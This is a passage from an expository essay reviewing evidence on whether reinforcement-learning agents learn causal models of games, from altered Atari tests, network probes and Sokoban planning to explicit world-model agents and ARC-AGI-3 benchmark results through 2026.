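Gamrian and Goldberg also tested how fast agents could relearn the game. If a trained agent has useful general knowledge, it should master a slightly altered game sooner than a new agent. They fine-tuned the trained network by continuing its training on the altered versions for 60 million frames. They also tried several variations, such as freezing some layers or resetting others. At best, the trained agents took as long to learn the altered games as new agents did. In the version with the fixed rectangle, new agents reliably passed 300 points, while trained agents struggled to pass 200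 in the same time.

A3C's old policy could still score 300 or more with the translated pictures, so the agent had a reusable skill that fine-tuning failed to use. An agent that relearns quickly probably has some knowledge that carries over, but slow relearning doesn't prove that an agent has none, because further training can damage what it knows or fail to use it.

### Looking for objects inside the network

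Researchers can also look for an agent's knowledge without relying on its score. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the ball's position, from a network's internal signals. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built a set of these tests for 22 Atari games. They used annotated copies of the games' code to find where the console's memory stores object positions, the score and other facts, and they trained a probe to predict each one.

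The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both wrong answers and missed cases. The first network in the table was untrained. The second learned, without rewards, to match parts of consecutive screens. The third learned from the correct answers, so its score shows roughly how well a network of this kind could do.

| | Breakout | Pong | Average of 22 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
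| Untrained network | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Network trained to match screens | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Network trained on the correct answers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

An untrained network scores 0.51 in Breakout, so a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. Probes therefore need an untrained network for comparison. Failure can also be misleading, because even the network trained on the correct answers averaged only 0.66 for small objects such as balls and missiles.

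None of these networks was playing a game. In a preliminary test, Anand and colleagues found that probes did poorly on networks trained with PPO to play. This gives the critics some support, since it suggests that the agents didn't keep a clear record of what was on the screen. But a Breakout player mainly needs to know where the ball is relative to the paddle, and the probes tested for the position of each separately.

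Finding an object's position in a network's internal signals also doesn't show that the network has a causal model. The network might store the information without using it, or use it without representing what the object does. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing the internal signal and seeing what happens. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did this with two networks that predict the next screens of Breakout and Pong. Probes could read object positions from both, and shifting the signals in the direction a probe had found changed the predictions accordingly. But these networks were trained specifically to predict the game, so the results don't show what a model-free agent represents.

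### Planning in Sokoban

The clearest evidence from inside a model-free agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In its 2017 blog post, Vicarious wrote that an algorithm could solve new Sokoban puzzles only by "truly modeling the game dynamics" so that it could reason forwards and backwards. Vicarious presented this kind of modeling as a strength of Schema Networks, which could solve larger puzzles after training on small ones.

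At the time, results from model-free agents were consistent with this. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported that such agents solved less than 60 per cent of generated levels after a billion steps of training. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) described a model-free agent that solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen, after training for a billion steps on 900,000 others.

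Their agent is model-free and has no built-in search procedure. Its network has three stacked memory layers, each of which stores information in a grid that matches the board. The network runs through the stack three times before each move. In the same tests, an ordinary convolutional network solved 92 per cent of the new levels. The imagination-augmented agent from 2017, which has a model for simulating future moves, solved 84 per cent.

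Guez and colleagues also looked for behaviour usually associated with planning. The agent had trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on puzzles with seven. When the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of the moderately difficult levels. A fixed table of reactions would gain nothing from waiting, but these results still came from watching the agent play.

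In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal signals of an agent with the same design. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes on the internal signals did far better than probes on the board itself, so the network was doing more than passing on its input.

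Together, the predictions for all the squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it would do later.

These plans evidently helped to determine the agent's moves. The researchers tested this with levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then changed the agent's internal signals to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels that tested its own path and 80.6 per cent of levels that tested a box's path. Changes of similar size in directions from untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8 and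 4.1 per cent, respectively.

Vicarious was therefore partly right about Sokoban, since this agent does seem to solve new puzzles by working forwards and backwards through the consequences of its moves. But designers didn't have to build in an explicit model, because ordinary model-free training produced the planning. That contradicts the post's general claim that deep reinforcement learning agents are "simply stimulus-response mappings", unless the phrase includes planning.

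The Sokoban result is also limited evidence of a causal model. Every puzzle used the same rule for pushing boxes, so the experiments don't show whether the agent could adapt if the rule changed. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

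These findings also don't show that A3C or DQN had a hidden plan in Breakout. The Sokoban agent had practised on a wide variety of levels, and players who don't think ahead do badly in Sokoban. The same method could still be useful in Breakout. Researchers could look for a signal that predicts where the ball will land, change that signal, and see whether the paddle moves to the new place. If it did, they could raise the paddle and check whether the prediction changed too.

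## Do agents with an explicit model of the game cope better?

If agents fail at altered games because they lack a causal model, an agent that has one should cope after equally narrow training. Researchers have tried to build such agents in several ways, from giving an agent a list of objects to having a language model write a game's rules as code. These agents often cope better, but their designers usually supplied much of what they needed to know, and some agents with a useful model still played badly.

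### Objects without causes

The simplest addition to an agent is a program that finds the objects on the screen. Blüml and colleagues tested three kinds of object-based agent on the 15 altered Atari games that they also gave to people. All three learned with PPO, only on the original games. One saw the usual picture with the background removed. Another fed a list of objects and their properties into a neural network. The third, called SCoBots, used such a list to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

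The agents that worked from lists coped well with changed colours, and the decision-tree agents lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Object-based agents generally held up better than PPO agents that saw only pixels. But when the gameplay changed, all three kinds of agent did much worse in most games.

The comparison is fairly even, because the learning algorithm and the games were the same, and mainly the input and the form of the policy differed. It suggests that finding the objects solves the visual part of the problem but leaves much of the rest unsolved.

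Symbolic input gives the positions of objects but not which of them moves the others. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found that agents with symbolic input, like those with pixels, used the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. Suppose the input lists heights as rows counted from the top of the screen, with the ball at row 120, the opponent at row 118 and the agent's own paddle at row 90. An agent that follows the ball moves down, and so does an agent that follows the opponent. If someone freezes the opponent at row 60, the first agent still moves down, but the second moves up because it doesn't use the ball's exact position, which is in its list.

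Relations between objects can transfer further than the objects themselves. In *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) describe DORA, a psychological model that learns relations such as "to the right of" from simple visual input. After learning Breakout by reinforcement learning, DORA played Pong successfully on its first attempt by drawing an analogy between the games. Moving the paddle right when the ball is to its right in Breakout corresponds to moving it up when the ball is above it in Pong. Switching from Breakout to Pong is a much larger change than raising a paddle. However, DORA transferred a rule for following the ball, which does not require a model of what makes the ball bounce.

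### Learning the rules in a ready-made language

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, learns what causes what in a game. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues designed it to learn new games as fast as people do (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). It describes each game in a small language made for simple video games, listing the kinds of object, how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.

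EMPA compares possible descriptions by how well they explain what it has seen. If $s$ is the sequence of game states so far and $a$ the agent's actions, the probability of a description $\theta$ is

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \;\propto\; p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of those states if the description is correct. The second is the description's prior probability, which is the same for every description. If red blocks vanish whenever the player touches them, a description in which the player pushes red blocks soon becomes very improbable. EMPA also experiments by planning routes that bring together kinds of objects it has never seen touch.

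The test had 90 games, made from 27 basic games and their variants. Twenty people played each one. Most games had four to six levels, with the same objects and rules in different layouts, and every object was a plain coloured block, so players couldn't guess its role from its picture. Tsividis and colleagues scored both how far and how fast each player got. For a player who finishes $n$ of a game's $N$ levels in $t$ steps, learning efficiency is

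$$\kappa = \frac{n}{N} \cdot \frac{n}{t}.$$

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 of them.

One game, Butterflies, comes close to an altered-game test. The player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. Double DQN solved the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but could not solve the fifth within a million, because its obstacles were arranged slightly differently. EMPA solved all five within 1,000 steps. The variants of the games did not test transfer, because no person played more than one variant of a game and the researchers measured how fast each player learned it.

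EMPA had large built-in advantages. It received objects, positions and collisions as symbols, and it described the games in part of the language they were written in. It considered only 14 kinds of effect when objects touch, and it assumed that the same contact always has the same effect. Even so, with ten kinds of object there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions, so finding a good one is an achievement. But the designers had made sure that the possible descriptions included a good one. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in games that fit the agent's assumptions less closely. They also don't regard Double DQN as a baseline for EMPA, because people finish most of these games while such an agent is still trying random moves.

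EMPA needed good exploration and planning as well as its model. When the researchers replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, it failed badly in games where the player must do several things in order before anything useful happens. Versions with a weaker planner could not win any levels of some games. An agent can therefore represent a game in the right way and still fail because it can't find the evidence it needs or work out what to do.

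### Rules as hundreds of small programs

In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested learned rules on altered Atari games. In their system, a large language model is given short stretches of play and writes small Python programs, each describing one regularity. One program might encode the rule that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The resulting model of Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps, grew to more than 4,000 lines.

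The system combines the programs by multiplying their predictions. If program $i$ gives the next observation $o'$ the probability $p_i(o')$ and has weight $\theta_i$, the combined prediction is

$$p(o') \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(o')^{\theta_i}.$$

Suppose one program gives a bounce a probability of 0.9 and has a weight of 1, while another gives it 0.4 and has a weight of 0.5. Raising each probability to the power of its weight and multiplying gives $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.57$ for a bounce and $0.1 \times \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.08$ for no bounce, so the combined probability of a bounce is about 0.88. A program that makes no prediction about the ball gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result. The system adjusts the weights to fit the recorded play and discards programs whose weights become very small.

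For each original game, the system started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, then practised for up to 3,000 steps. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents. The altered Montezuma's Revenge had a new map with more enemies and ladders. The system received no demonstration of either altered game. The table gives final scores. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and a score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent reached the key.

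| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, one program for all the rules | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

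In the altered Pong, PoE-World kept about three quarters of its lead over random play, but it lost heavily in both versions. PPO played far better after 20 million steps. Those PPO agents seem to have learned each version separately, so their scores don't show how an agent trained on ordinary Pong would cope with three balls. Some of PoE-World's practice may also have taken place in the altered versions, in which case these were not strictly zero-shot tests.

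The two scores of 100 are less reliable than they look. In nine attempts, the planner reached the key five times in the original Montezuma's Revenge and four times in the altered one. On 1,000 frames from random play, the model predicted the entire next scene correctly 31 per cent of the time in the original game and 43 per cent in the altered one. The model carried over to the new map, but it was far from complete in either game.

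An explicit model helps only to the extent that it describes the game well. WorldCoder is a useful control because it also writes an explicit model and had the same demonstrations. Its programs had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map in Montezuma's Revenge. It never reached the key in that game, and in altered Pong it scored only one point more than random play.

PoE-World also had help that PPO did not. It received a list of objects, and the researchers had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two. Its demonstrations showed how the important objects behave, while PPO had to learn everything by trial and error. Its language model was probably also trained on text about both games. That alone can't explain much, because the same kind of model did no better than random play when it chose the moves directly.

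### When the model misidentifies an object

*AXIOM* (2025) introduced an agent that finds objects in the picture for itself and uses no neural network. Its designers built in the assumptions that a scene consists of objects, that each object moves in straight stretches, and that its motion may change when it comes near another object. The agent learns from the game how many objects and object types there are, how each type moves, and which encounters bring rewards or penalties.

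The developers compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free agent, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of the game. Each agent had 10,000 steps in each of ten simple games made for the purpose. In Hunt, AXIOM collected a total reward of 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. The paper describes AXIOM as at least equal to the others in every game, but its average score was lower than theirs in Cross (−68, against −48 and −27) and Drive (−49, against −37 and −45). When the developers tuned the distance at which objects interact for each game, AXIOM's scores rose to −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive, so a small piece of extra knowledge from the designers made a large difference.

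Halfway through some runs, the developers changed the colour or shape of every object. New shapes had little effect on AXIOM. After a colour change, it treated the familiar objects as new types and had to relearn how they behave. Its score dipped and then recovered. AXIOM was still learning during this test, unlike a trained DQN, whose network stays fixed.

The developers could prevent this loss by telling AXIOM that colours might change, so that it identified objects by shape alone. The rules it had learned were still correct, but it had stopped applying them because it no longer recognized the objects. An agent needs to know what makes two objects the same kind before it can use its causal knowledge. AXIOM has not been shown to do this in Atari games, and its developers say that engineers, not the agent, chose its basic assumptions.

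### Neural networks that learn to predict the game

An agent can also learn a predictive model without being given objects or a language for describing rules. Dreamer learns to predict a compressed version of the game and practises on its own predictions. MuZero learns to predict rewards and the value of situations, and searches ahead for good moves.

Such a model, if trained on one configuration, has the same ambiguity as a policy. If it has learned only that the ball turns around at a certain row, an agent that plans with it will go to the wrong place once someone raises the paddle. More data of the same kind may not help. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that Diamond, a neural model that predicts the game's images, sometimes generated images of players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play.

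More varied training makes these models more useful. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Ankesh Anand, Jessica Hamrick and others at DeepMind (2021) tested MuZero on unseen Procgen levels. Planning, training the network to predict more about what it would observe, and adding training levels all helped, and the combination beat earlier agents. But the same methods did not consistently help a simulated robot arm perform new tasks. A learned model therefore seems to help in combination with varied training, which does not quite fit the missing-model claim.

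*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMET, a more structured approach that extracts the objects from games such as Pong and Freeway and searches for formulas that reproduce how they move. A person reading a formula that calculates the opponent's position from the ball's could spot the shortcut in Pong. The agent would still have to plan with the formulas.

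### What did the designers supply?

Most of these systems learned the particular rules of their games, but their designers chose the terms for expressing those rules. That choice accounts for much of their success, as it did for Schema Networks. EMPA's rules specify what happens when two objects touch, wherever they are on the screen, and PoE-World's programs mostly describe movement and contact. The designers chose these terms because they knew that contact usually matters in video games and that exact screen position usually doesn't.

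A critic of pixel-based agents can reasonably defend building in this knowledge, since people bring similar expectations to a new game. The results are good evidence that such knowledge helps agents learn quickly and transfer what they have learned. They are much weaker evidence that it must be built in, because none of these tests trained a pixel-based network extensively on many other games before introducing the new one.

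### Games that are new to every player

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to that test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, released it in March 2026 and describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and waits for the player's next move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, and left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures.

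Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt.

The score depends on how few moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the agent takes $a$ moves, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score nothing. An agent can therefore total 70 per cent by finishing every level with about 20 per cent more moves than the baseline on each.

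The players are mostly large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text, code and images. At launch the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The results were very different by the end of the year.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Best score listed by ARC Prize |
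|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.72% |

The September figure for the standard setup comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the two November figures for that setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). Most of the figures in the last column come from ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't list the setup that produced them.

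The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a provider's own adapter, it can also keep its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the effect of keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing older material. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every model to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI was also objecting that the test was unfair, but because of the test conditions rather than narrow training.

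### Models that the players write for themselves

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules in its notes and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Astra devised this shorthand as it played, whereas EMPA's designers had supplied its language for describing games. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

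In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus, who had used the Breakout result against deep learning in 2018, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of its world. He added that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and that outsiders knew little about how the system worked. His claim of vindication is fair, since Astra does what he had long said AI systems should do. But Astra also counts against the idea that designers have to build such models in, unless OpenAI added a component for this and hasn't described it.

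Other results suggest that writing the rules down helps. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had language models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened, and use it to plan. With its network unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without this procedure and 95.35 per cent with it.

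The explicit model may not account for all of that gain. The procedure also preserves what the player has learned, and OpenAI had tripled its scores by improving memory alone. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. The games were also public, so their designs could have influenced the procedure and made the results seriously misleading. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with a procedure researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game but stayed at 0 in another.

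The prize competition is better protected, because its final ranking uses private games and the programs run without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short series of moves, and keep files of the rules they have confirmed and those they have ruled out. The network does not train on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of recording the rules.

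### Does "never asked to generalize" still apply?

A defender of DQN could point out that the paddle's height never changed during training. The models that scored below 1 per cent in March are hard to defend in this way, because their training had covered a very wide range of tasks. They still could not work out simple games that untrained people solved. Wide experience was evidently not enough at that point, at least without better memory and reasoning.

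The later scores show that networks with broad training can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, without a designer's list of possible rules. This helps defenders of deep learning, because it is now much harder to argue that the failures of Atari agents reveal a permanent limit on neural networks. The scores don't show that broad training alone made the difference, because the November models also differed from the March models in how they reasoned and what they could remember.

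It has also become harder to tell whether a game is new to a model. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving one of the foundation's earlier puzzles, used the correct colour for each number although its instructions never gave the colour code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the puzzles were well represented in Gemini's training data. It also warns that developers could generate and train on huge numbers of similar tasks, which would make an unfamiliar game more like a new Procgen level. The foundation made the private games different from the public ones to guard against this.

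ARC-AGI-3 also tests something different from the raised-paddle version of Breakout. Its players expect an unknown game and can experiment, whereas the Breakout agent had no warning of the change and no chance to learn from it. A model that investigates a new game well might still rely on old habits when a familiar game is altered.
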